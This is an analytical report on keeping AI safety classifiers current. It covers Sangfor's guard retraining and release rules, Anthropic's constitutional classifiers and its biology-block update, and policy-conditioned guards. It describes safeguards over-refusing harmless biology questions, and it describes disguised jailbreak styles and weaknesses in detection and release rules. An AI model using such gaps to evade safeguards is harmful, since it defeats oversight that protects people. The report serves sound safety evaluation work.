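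Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training, but Sangfor's results don't test this. GRPO training made three more passes through data that covered every old threat, and no guard in the comparison received the same amount of extra supervised training. The gain could come from the extra passes, the heavier weight on difficult examples or reinforcement learning itself.

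GRPO raised the score on every threat the guard had learned, but it lowered the score on mathematical notation, a disguise Sangfor had not yet added, from 73.19 to 68.67. Supervised training on role play had improved detection of mathematical notation, and this drop erased most of that gain. The test set has 910 conversations, so a few odd items can't explain the drop, but another training run might have turned out differently. At version 1, GRPO raised the score on physical-harm misinformation, which the guard had also not yet learned, from 69.35 to 71.29.

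A developer wouldn't normally see a loss like this, because nobody tests for threats that haven't been identified yet. A developer could look for such a loss by leaving a known harm out of training and keeping a test set for it, but the guard would then protect less well against that harm.

### Selecting examples by the guard's mistakes

Ming and colleagues tested the selection step in the gambling and role-play rounds, where the original guard failed in opposite ways. It missed 57% of harmful gambling conversations. In the role-play round, it caught 97% of harmful conversations but also flagged 67% of harmless ones.

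| Training examples kept | Gambling recall | Gambling false positives | Role-play recall | Role-play false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.62% | 1.40% |
| Hard examples only | 89.92% | 8.77% | 89.37% | 3.11% |
| Hard, plus more easy ones from the weak side | 96.64% | 8.02% | 95.32% | 1.40% |
| Hard, plus more easy ones from the strong side (Sangfor's choice) | 98.88% | 1.50% | 97.70% | 1.71% |

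Training the guard only on examples it had got wrong made it much worse, as the evidence on replay would suggest. The paper reports a loss of eight to nine F1 points in both rounds. But for role play, the printed F1 of 89.37 repeats the recall figure, and the error rates imply an F1 of about 93.6, so the loss there was closer to five points.

Sangfor's selection did about as well as the full batch. With selection, the guard made nine fewer errors on 756 gambling conversations than with the full batch, and slightly more on role play. The benefit of selection is a slightly smaller training set. If every round includes the original 200,000 records, dropping up to half of each new batch saves at most about 5% of the data after six updates. Ming and colleagues report the effect of selection only on the new threat, so the experiment can't show whether it helps the guard keep detecting earlier ones.

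The paper does not test training Sangfor's guard on the six threats one after another with new data alone, so it does not show how much forgetting joint retraining prevented. The closest comparison is AdaptiveGuard, which fine-tunes a deployed guard on unfamiliar inputs. It did worse than Sangfor's guard on all six threats, but the two also differ in other ways.

### Hours per round and the threat that failed

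A typical round takes about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, five to generate data, three to check and select it, and six to train on eight H100 GPUs. GRPO adds about eight hours. Sangfor's earlier process, in which staff labelled data by hand and retrained several times, took 40 to 90 hours per threat.

This is affordable because the guard is small. Cho and colleagues quote a little over $30 an hour for a machine with eight A100 GPUs, an older model than the H100. At that price, six hours of training would cost about $200. The cost of compute is therefore a weak reason for a developer with a guard of this size to accept forgetting.

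Over the two months, 15 new threats needed an update, and the system handled 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate examples were weak in that language, and after two failed attempts Sangfor passed the threat to its staff. Before the system, staff could deal with three or four threats a month.

"Handled" means the guard passed Sangfor's own release rule. Ming and colleagues chose six of the 15 threats as representative and give no scores for the other eight that passed, so the half-point average doesn't measure how well the guard retained those eight.

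### A release rule that lets losses add up

After supervised training, the system chooses what to do next based on the guard's F1 on the new threat and the largest drop from the previous version's F1 on any earlier threat.

- If the new threat scores below 90, the system generates new data.
- If it scores at least 95 and no earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points, the guard goes into production.
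- In all other cases, the guard goes through GRPO and takes the test again.

Each version is compared only with the one before it, so permitted losses can accumulate. The table shows what the classical Chinese score would be if every update after the first lowered it by the full 5 points.

| Version | Lowest F1 the rule would allow | Actual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.65 | 96.65 |
| 2 | 91.65 | 96.11 |
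| 3 | 86.65 | 95.56 |
| 4 | 81.65 | 95.23 |
| 5 | 76.65 | 96.41 |
| 6 | 71.65 | 96.24 |

Every update could have followed the rule and still left version 6 worse at detecting classical Chinese attacks than the original guard, which scored 72.68. The training method prevented this, but the rule would have done little if that method had failed gradually.

Drug regulators call this problem "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical classifiers in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Each proposed update made one measure 0.025 worse and the other 0.0125 better, alternating between recall and the share of correctly cleared patients. A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version, with a margin of 0.05, kept approving updates until both measures were clearly worse than at the start. Rules that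 compared each update with every previously approved version limited the decline.

Comparing only with the first version creates a different problem, because a model that has lost much of its later improvement can still look acceptable next to the original. This happened in another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, where the models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Sangfor could avoid both problems by comparing each threat's score with its best in any released version, as the forgetting measure does. The Classical Chinese score could then never have fallen below 91.65.

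Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, suggest measuring losses against a fixed reference or capping their total across all updates. They also show that a passing measured score is weak evidence that the true loss is within the limit. In simulations with 512 test examples per category, they created an update whose true loss in one category was slightly over the limit. A rule based only on the measured score, like Sangfor's, released it about 41% of the time, compared with less than 3% for a rule that required statistical evidence that the loss was within the limit.

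The 5-point allowance also permits a larger drop in recall, because it applies to F1. The physical-harm test set has 128 harmful conversations and 56 harmless ones, and version 5's score implies that it missed two of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. Its successor could have missed 14 and still passed with an F1 of 94.21, even though recall would have dropped from 98% to 89%.

Stricter statistics need more data or a better test. With the general-purpose bound that Zhang and colleagues use, showing that recall has fallen by less than 5 points takes about 2,400 harmful examples, even if the two versions score the same. Sangfor's largest set has 2,034. When Zhang and colleagues experimented on handwritten digits, with about 36 examples per class, the test rejected every update, including some that had improved the network. Rejecting a good guard also does harm, because the old one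 keeps missing the new threat.

A sharper test counts only the conversations on which the two versions differ. If the new guard misses no more than two of the 128 harmful conversations that the old one caught, a binomial calculation rules out a true loss of 5 points or more with 95% confidence. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a full procedure on this principle. When two versions agree on a conversation, its label can't affect the difference in their accuracy, so people need to label only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 1% of live traffic, we know without any labels that their accuracy can't differ by more than one percentage point. For a guard this is only a partial check, because all the traffic in a rare category could fall within that 1%.

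Balachandran also warns that repeated use makes a fixed test set less reliable. Sangfor's system retrains and retests any guard that fails, and the scores that decide whether a guard is released appear to come from the same test sets as the published results. A guard that is retested enough times will eventually pass partly by luck. The effect should be small in the six published rounds, since four guards passed on the first attempt and the other two passed after one repair.

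The rule as stated also leaves out the six general benchmarks. It covers only the new threat and those added in earlier rounds, so it doesn't separately check the ten categories that existed before the first update. The four-point drop on OpenAI's moderation data did not count towards the release decision, and a 20-point drop would not have either. Adding a test set for each original category, with limits on recall and false positives, would fix this without changing the training.

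## Anthropic's biology classifier: rewriting the rules and retraining

Sangfor starts an update when its guard has missed a threat, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, updated a classifier in August 2026 because it was blocking too many harmless questions about biology. Anthropic trains its classifiers from written rules, which it calls a constitution, so it began the update by rewriting those rules.

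### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method:

1. The developer writes a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests that span both lists, then answers them. Another model removes any refusals.
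3. Automated tools translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the examples, so that the classifier learns the topic and not the wording.
4. The developer fine-tunes two language models on this data and a pool of ordinary harmless conversations. One model checks what users write and the other checks what Claude writes.
5. The developer sets thresholds that catch as much harm as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen limit.

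The classifier that checks Claude's answers gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. Text that a user has already seen cannot be taken back, and a stopped answer stays stopped, so the highest score so far decides the outcome. Training on that maximum alone was unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved to it gradually, using

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}s_\tau$$

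where $s_t$ is the score at token $t$, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If the scores so far are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, then $p_t$ is 0.3 at the start of training, 0.5 when $\omega$ is 0.5, and 0.7 at the end.

The labels come from the rules, so changing a rule changes the labels of all the data generated from it. A developer who moves a topic from one list to the other doesn't have to search old examples for outdated labels, as in the gambling example earlier. Only the pool of ordinary conversations could still contain outdated labels.

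Sharma and colleagues found that including data generated from the harmless list improved detection of attacks by over 40%, compared with keeping only the general pool. A classifier trained on few examples of permitted chemistry tends to give such content high scores. The developer then has to raise the threshold, so the classifier misses more attacks.

### A new constitution for chemical weapons

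Sharma and colleagues built a prototype with a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product. They then improved the method and trained new classifiers with a constitution covering only chemical weapons.

Anthropic tested the new classifiers on 5,681 disguised requests that used techniques absent from the training data. Claude with the classifiers blocked over 95% of these, compared with 14% for Claude alone. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

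Every request in the test was a version of one of ten questions, so the test varied the disguises much more than the content. The results are good evidence that the classifiers recognized harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises, but weaker evidence that they covered every rule in the constitution.

The experiment also replaced one set of harms with another instead of adding to the first. The new classifiers were not meant to detect harms unrelated to chemical weapons. Their harmless list even included phishing scams and ransomware, to train them to ignore other kinds of harm. A developer who later wanted the same classifier to catch ransomware would have to take it off that list, or the generated data would contradict itself. Sharma and colleagues did not report how the chemical-weapons classifiers scored on the earlier constitution, so the result shows that new rules can quickly produce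 a working classifier, but not whether it still detects the old harms.

The new classifiers started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku without any safety training. Versions with safety training made worse classifiers, probably because they had already learned other criteria for harm. For example, one might treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, even though the constitution made finer distinctions. An existing classifier might likewise retain its old boundary, which is a reason to start from a base model when moving the boundary, as Sangfor does when adding threats.

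False alarms were concentrated among harmless requests close to the prohibited topics. On 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude would have answered, about nine times the increase in refusals on ordinary traffic. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much more technical. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem was the smaller ones' limited ability in chemistry.

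### How Fable 5's biology block became broad

In 2025, Anthropic told TIME that it was trying to target only the most dangerous misuses with its biology safeguards (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). When it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the company said it was no longer certain this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work.

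Anthropic therefore added a classifier that detected most requests about biology and chemistry. When it triggered, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Outside testers ran into the block immediately. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Anthropic reported that all of Fable 5's safeguards together were triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

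The older, narrow classifier kept running alongside the new one, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Adding the broad block this way could not make the narrow classifier forget anything, because its weights did not change. RouteGuard gets the same advantage by freezing its experts.

### Why block broadly first

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the reasoning in terms of a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. With a wide margin, the classifier misses a harmful request only if the request looks much safer than it is. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

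The right width depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Suppose answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as wrongly refusing a harmless one. Refusing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above roughly one in 1,000, even though almost every request near that threshold is harmless. Rerouting requests to another model makes false alarms less damaging, since the user still gets an answer. If a false alarm then does a tenth as much damage as a wrongful refusal, the threshold for rerouting falls to about one in 10,000.

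*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the 2025 system, which applies the same logic within a single safeguard. A probe that takes little compute reads Claude's internal vectors and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The probe can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic, 87% less than the original, and added only about 1% to computing costs.

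A broad block is also easier to build, because deciding whether a question concerns biology is much simpler than deciding whether a question about a virus could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology.

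Starting with a broad block also makes mistakes easier to find. Every false alarm triggers a fallback that the developer can log, and the user may complain. Missed harms often leave no such trace, so a developer who started with a narrow block would need another way to find them. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues had already found that they could reduce false alarms by expanding the harmless list to include topics that an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked.

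Blocking a whole subject can stop harms within it that nobody has thought of. Narrowing the block gives up some of this protection. How much depends on whether the new rules list what to allow and block the rest, or list what to block and allow the rest. Anthropic describes making detailed exceptions for harmless uses, which sounds more like the first approach, but a classifier trained on examples might still misclassify an unfamiliar harm as a permitted use.

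### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology constitution with advice from experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

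A fall in fallbacks can come from several kinds of change:

- The developer can decide to allow content that it used to block. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because Anthropic now let the model look for software vulnerabilities.
- Raising the threshold lets through every request that scores just below the new line, harmful ones included.
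- Better training can lower the scores of harmless requests without lowering those of harmful ones.

Anthropic attributes the biology improvement to better training. It says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful purposes. Anthropic's diagram also shows a smaller safety margin than at launch.

Work on the 2025 prototype suggests that a large improvement of this kind is possible. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the same subject matter, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The improved system also let fewer harmful answers through on a sample of prompts from people hired to attack the prototype. But those people had aimed their prompts at the prototype's weaknesses, so the comparison favours the improved system.

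Tightening a classifier can instead increase false positives. After Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in June to block more, the classifier flagged more harmless coding requests.

### What a narrower boundary can lose

The August update moved the boundary of an existing category rather than adding a new harm, but it could still have weakened detection of old harms. Questions about how a virus spreads use much of the same vocabulary as questions about how to make it spread faster, so training a classifier to allow the first could make it less likely to flag the second.

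Suppose the launch classifier rerouted 1,000 requests in a test, and 100 of them were harmful or dual-use. The table shows two possible updates that each cut fallbacks by 85%.

| | At launch | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests rerouted | 900 | 50 | 80 |
| Harmful or dual-use requests rerouted | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Total fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Share of earlier true detections kept | – | 100% | 70% |

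Update A removes only false alarms, while update B also loses 30 of the 100 true detections. Both reduce fallbacks by the same amount, so we can't tell from Anthropic's 85% figure which is closer to what happened. If the real update lost no true detections, then at least 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch must have been false alarms. That is plausible for a classifier that blocked almost everything in biology.

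Anthropic described the 85% figure in August as the fall in all biology fallbacks, but in September as the fall in fallbacks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. In the table's example, an 85% fall in the 900 harmless fallbacks would leave 135. If all 100 true detections were kept, total fallbacks would fall by 76.5%. Both descriptions can be right if elementary questions made up nearly all of the original fallbacks, or if fallbacks on other requests fell by a similar share.

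Moving the boundary also makes some labels in the old test set wrong, as happened when Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails. To measure forgetting, the developer needs to separate the requests that both constitutions block from those that only the old one blocks, and count lost detections only in the first group. This separation matters less when a developer adds a separate category, because the old labels for harmful content usually stay valid.

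Regenerating the data helps because the classifier can train on examples from both sides of the new boundary at once. Some old harms may still be poorly represented, since a language model may write many examples for one rule and few useful ones for another. If Anthropic retrained from a base model, a drop in detection of old harms would not strictly be forgetting, because the new classifier never learned the old boundary, but the effect would be the same for anyone relying on the safeguard.

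### The missing recall figures

Anthropic says it verified that the updated classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It published no recall figures for the classifier before or after the update, and no breakdown by type of biological harm. The announcement also leaves out the new constitution, the size of the test and which model the retraining started from.

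Keeping the exact rules private may make them harder to evade, but an overall recall figure would reveal little to an attacker. A useful check could also be small. If the new classifier caught all of 300 randomly chosen harmful requests that the old one had caught, the binomial test described for Sangfor's guard would rule out a loss of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues similarly advised developers to test whether a new system that looks better overall has become weak against a particular kind of attack.

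If the update did lose detections, the older, narrow classifier may limit the damage by catching the worst requests that the updated one misses, as long as it still runs. But Anthropic built the broad classifier because it doubted that the narrow one covered enough, so the requests most likely to go undetected are those that only the broad classifier used to catch.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, states that the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The card has separate sections on how well the cybersecurity safeguards cover harmful requests and withstand attacks, but its table of contents lists no such sections for biology.

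### Requests that no rewrite can separate

Some harmless requests are identical to harmful ones. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and may ask the same questions as someone who wants to use it as a weapon. No classifier that reads only the conversation can reliably tell these requests apart, however carefully its developer writes the rules.

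Anthropic addresses this by vetting researchers. Those approved under its Life Sciences Verification Program can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions on biology. In September, everyone else's questions about life sciences research still went to an Opus model. The programme continued with the next version, released in November, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life sciences researchers to apply through it.

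## Writing the new category into the prompt

Anthropic turns its written rules into training data, so it has to retrain its classifier whenever the rules change. A policy-conditioned guard instead receives the rules in its prompt each time it classifies a message. To add gambling facilitation, a developer writes a definition and appends it to the list of categories in the prompt. The rule applies from the next message until the developer deletes the text.

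### What changes when the weights do not

A policy-conditioned guard with weights $\theta$ estimates the probability that a message $x$ is unsafe under a policy $P$:

$$p_\theta(\text{unsafe}\mid x, P)$$

Writing a new category into the prompt replaces the policy $P$ with a longer policy $P'$ and, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change the weights $\theta$. Catastrophic forgetting happens through changes to the weights, so it can't happen here. If the developer goes back to $P$, the guard gives the same probabilities as before.

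The guard's answers on old harms can still change, because the policy is part of the input for every message. Suppose a request for a scam script scores 0.70 under the old policy and 0.45 once the prompt also defines gambling. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard misses it. For users the effect is the same as forgetting, although the developer can reverse it by editing the policy.

The method also relies on the guard applying the definition in its prompt, and its training may not have taught it to do that. If every training example comes with the same list of categories, the list never helps predict the answer, so the model can learn to ignore it.

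### Guards compared with the models they came from

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, tested whether guards follow a policy they were not trained on. They put two policies, one at a time, into the prompts of five guards and compared each guard with the general-purpose model it was built from. The first policy was the 12 core categories of AEGIS2.0, which resemble the categories these guards trained on. The second was less familiar to the guards. It came from Bloomberg, where most of the researchers work, and has eight categories of financial-services risk, such as financial misconduct and disclosure of confidential information.

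The table gives F1 on the safe-or-unsafe verdict.

| Guard | Familiar policy, guard | Familiar policy, general model | Financial policy, guard | Financial policy, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

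On the financial policy, four of the five guards did worse than the models they came from. The financial prompts don't seem much harder, since the four larger general models scored about the same on both policies. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 55% of the harmful financial prompts and its general counterpart caught 83%, with nearly equal precision (0.80 and 0.79). Some of that gap already existed, because Llama Guard also trailed by 0.06 on the familiar policy.

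Four of the five guards were better than their general counterparts at naming financial categories, as measured by category F1. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, scored 0.53 compared with 0.50. The paper's text reports a fall for this guard from 0.47 on the familiar policy to 0.38 on the financial one, but its table shows a rise from 0.51 to 0.53. On Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark that mixes familiar and unfamiliar categories, the general model was better at naming categories in all five pairs.

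### Forgetting how to follow a policy

Released guards differ from general models in many ways, so Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small general model, on about 24,000 prompts from AEGIS2.0, always with the same 12 categories in the prompt. Its category F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.80 on this training policy but fell from 0.19 to 0.02 on the financial policy. Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.48 to 0.80 on the training policy and fell from 0.19 to 0.01 on the financial policy.

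Both models lost a general skill, weak to begin with, of looking up a category in whatever list the prompt contains. They did not forget the financial categories themselves, because they had never learned them. Tests on old harm categories would miss this kind of forgetting, because scores on the training policy go up.

The verdicts worsened less than the category labels. After fine-tuning, the Llama model still flagged 55% of harmful financial prompts, with a precision of 0.99, but it almost never gave the right category. Scores for individual categories suggest this is because the models answer with a code such as S3, and the same code means different things in different policies. The table gives category F1, in percent, for harms that appear in both the training policy and one of the test policies. The last column shows the same model after the modified training described below.

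| Harm | Code in training | Code in the test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Modified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime (Do-Not-Answer) | S3 | S3 | 76 | 69 |
| Sexual content (Do-Not-Answer) | S2 | S8 | 3 | 16 |
| Hate speech (Do-Not-Answer) | S8 | S7 | 0 | 11 |
| Personal privacy (Do-Not-Answer) | S9 | S2 | 4 | 6 |
| Personal information (financial policy) | S9 | S7 | 2 | 82 |

The fine-tuned model did well on crime, the one harm here whose code stayed the same, and failed on the others. It had probably memorized that crime is S3 and privacy is S9, and gave those codes without using the list. After a renumbering like Meta's, a guard like this one would mislabel most harms. Adding a new category at the end would keep the old codes correct, but a guard trained only on S1 to S12 would have had no training in outputting S13.

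### Training on altered policies

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Augmented Policy Training, varies the policy during training so that the model can't get the right answer without reading it. They kept the 24,096 original examples and added one altered copy of each, in one of two ways:

- **Deleting categories.** They removed between one and five random categories and renumbered the rest, so a drug question labelled S5 might become S3. Harmful prompts always kept at least one category that they violated.
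- **Editing definitions.** They asked a large language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to change the policy so that a safe prompt became unsafe. For a request for a list of insults, it extended the harassment category to cover such lists. For a question about whether people may eat any animal, it wrote a new category, S13, on the ethical treatment of animals.

| Model and training | Verdict F1, training policy | Verdict F1, financial policy | Category F1, training policy | Category F1, financial policy |
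|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, none | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, altered policies | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B, altered policies | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

The altered policies restored the lost skill and improved on it, but lowered category F1 on the training policy by one or two points. The Llama model's financial verdicts were better than those of Llama Guard 3 8B, which is eight times larger, but it was still worse at naming the category (0.39 compared with 0.53). For Gemma's verdicts, the method only undid the damage from fine-tuning, reaching 0.80 compared with the untouched model's 0.81.

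More data alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers duplicated the original examples instead of altering them, the Llama model's verdict F1 on the financial policy was 0.67. Deleting categories without editing definitions gave 0.77. Editing definitions without deleting categories gave 0.67, because the model caught every harmful prompt but half of the prompts it flagged were safe. Every edit had turned a safe prompt into an unsafe one, so the model probably learned to flag too many prompts.

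During development, the researchers checked their models on 800 other prompts from the dataset that includes the financial policy, so that policy was not entirely new to them. On a medical ethics benchmark not used in development, the Llama model caught 99% of harmful prompts, compared with 95% for the untouched model. Category F1 rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. The benchmark has no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to measure whether either model flags too much.

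The training data may also contain a shortcut. As the paper describes the procedure, policies with a thirteenth category appear only alongside prompts that violate it, so a guard could learn to answer "unsafe, S13" whenever the list contains S13. Only one of the test policies has 13 or more categories, and its test contains no harmless prompts, so the results can't show whether this happened. Pairing some of the new categories with harmless prompts would remove the shortcut. Before using such a guard, a developer could check for the shortcut by adding an irrelevant category to the old policy and counting false alarms.

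### Practice on many kinds of rule

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, went further and trained guard models on rules of all kinds. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined them into 40,000 policies. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data.

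DynaGuard-8B scored an F1 of 73.1% on DynaBench, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. To test Llama Guard, the researchers added a fifteenth category called "Policy Violations" and pasted the whole policy into it. A developer would add a harm to Llama Guard the same way without training. However, most of the rules concern business conduct, so the score is weaker evidence of how Llama Guard would handle a new category of harm.

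The researchers also varied the training data for a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives F1 in percent on WildGuard's test set, which covers ordinary harms, and on DynaBench.

| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety data only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied rules only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, with twice the supervised examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

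Training on varied rules transferred well to ordinary harms, even though the rules didn't include a list of harm categories. Training on safety data helped rule-following much less. With the same total amount of data, an even mix of the two scored 2.4 points lower on WildGuard than safety data alone, and 8.7 points lower on DynaBench than rules alone. A guard that needs to do both well therefore has to either accept slightly lower performance on each or be trained on more data.

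Safety data reduced rule-following in Liu and colleagues' experiment but not here. One reason may be that Hoover and colleagues rewrote the safety datasets as many short policies, including 60 for WildGuard, so the policy in the prompt still varied. Another may be that DynaBench tests only whether models can tell if a conversation breaks any rule, and Liu and colleagues' models were also much better at reaching a verdict than at identifying the category.

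DynaGuard-8B was still wrong on 61% of test cases involving rules with several clauses, compared with 1.4% of those about industry-specific policies. Definitions of harm often have several clauses because they list exceptions for news, medicine or education.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that training on one set of policies may not help much with another. They trained the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, such as a single prompt, a long conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. They then added policies from the training set of PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether an agent's actions break a stated policy. F1 rose from 64.8% to 70.3% on that benchmark, but only from 74.9% to 75.3% on DynaBench.

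The formats made a much bigger difference. Training on varied formats raised the DynaBench score from 56.7% to 74.9% before any policies were added, so some failures on new policies may come from an unfamiliar layout rather than the rule itself. The guard also kept its old abilities, losing an average of 0.35 points across eight tests on prompts and responses. Its training cases came from some of the same datasets as those tests, so the training worked partly as replay.

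### Reasoning from the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025 with 20 and 120 billion parameters, write out their reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends them for new or changing harms, and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier. The models are public versions of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments under a given policy. OpenAI says that updating a policy in production takes less time than retraining a classifier.

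OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. This suggests using the prompt to cover a new harm immediately while collecting examples to retrain a guard. A company that can retrain as quickly as Sangfor might need the written rule for only a day or so.

Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. In some launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning.

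To save compute, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm, and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. If these classifiers have never been trained on gambling, they may not flag gambling requests, and adding a definition of gambling to Safety Reasoner's prompt would have no effect on the requests they miss. The developer would then have to retrain a small classifier, at the risk of it forgetting old harms, or add another one.

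### New rules and changed boundaries

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that combines the two approaches. The guard learned its 28 default categories in training, so the prompt doesn't have to define them. Developers can use the prompt to add categories or change the scope of existing ones. For training, a language model wrote rules that added, widened or narrowed a category. Some of these rules reversed the original label, and others left it unchanged. The guard gives the category in the first token of its answer, and the explanation that follows is optional, so it can give a verdict without the delay of reasoning.

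Alibaba tested the 8-billion-parameter version on two of its own test sets. One adds rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property, and the other widens or narrows existing categories.

| Model | Recall, new rules | Precision, new rules | Recall, changed scope | Precision, changed scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
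| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

All four models applied new rules with almost no false alarms, but when the scope of a category changed, between a third and a half of their flags were wrong. This is most likely because they had learned to classify some content as harmful and kept flagging it after a narrowed rule allowed it. If so, the prompt works better for adding a category than for relaxing one, as Anthropic did with biology.

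The general model Qwen3-8B scored an F1 of 0.92 on new rules, about the same as the specialized guard YuFeng-XGuard's 0.91, but only when it wrote out its reasoning. Without reasoning it scored 0.49. YuFeng-XGuard's advantage is therefore mainly speed. Its smaller version, with 0.6 billion parameters, wasn't trained on changing rules.

*SingGuard* (2026), about an Ant Group guard that also handles images, warns that a model may not adapt to a new policy placed in its prompt. The guard is trained on the same content under different policies, with the label recomputed for each policy. Some examples omit the rule that the content violates, so the correct label is "safe". Augmented Policy Training has no such examples, since it always keeps a category that the harmful prompt violates.

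Ant Group tested SingGuard on 2,000 examples with changing rules. Some examples contain a rule that matches the content, and others contain an irrelevant rule as a distraction. In its slower mode, which checks the rules one by one, SingGuard was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. SingGuard still got about one in four wrong, so developers should test a written rule before relying on it.

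### Whether a longer policy disturbs the old categories

A new definition might interfere with old ones in several ways. If two definitions overlap, the guard may give an old harm the new label. A definition with many exceptions for harmless content may make the guard more lenient in general. A long list of definitions may also be harder to apply than a short one.

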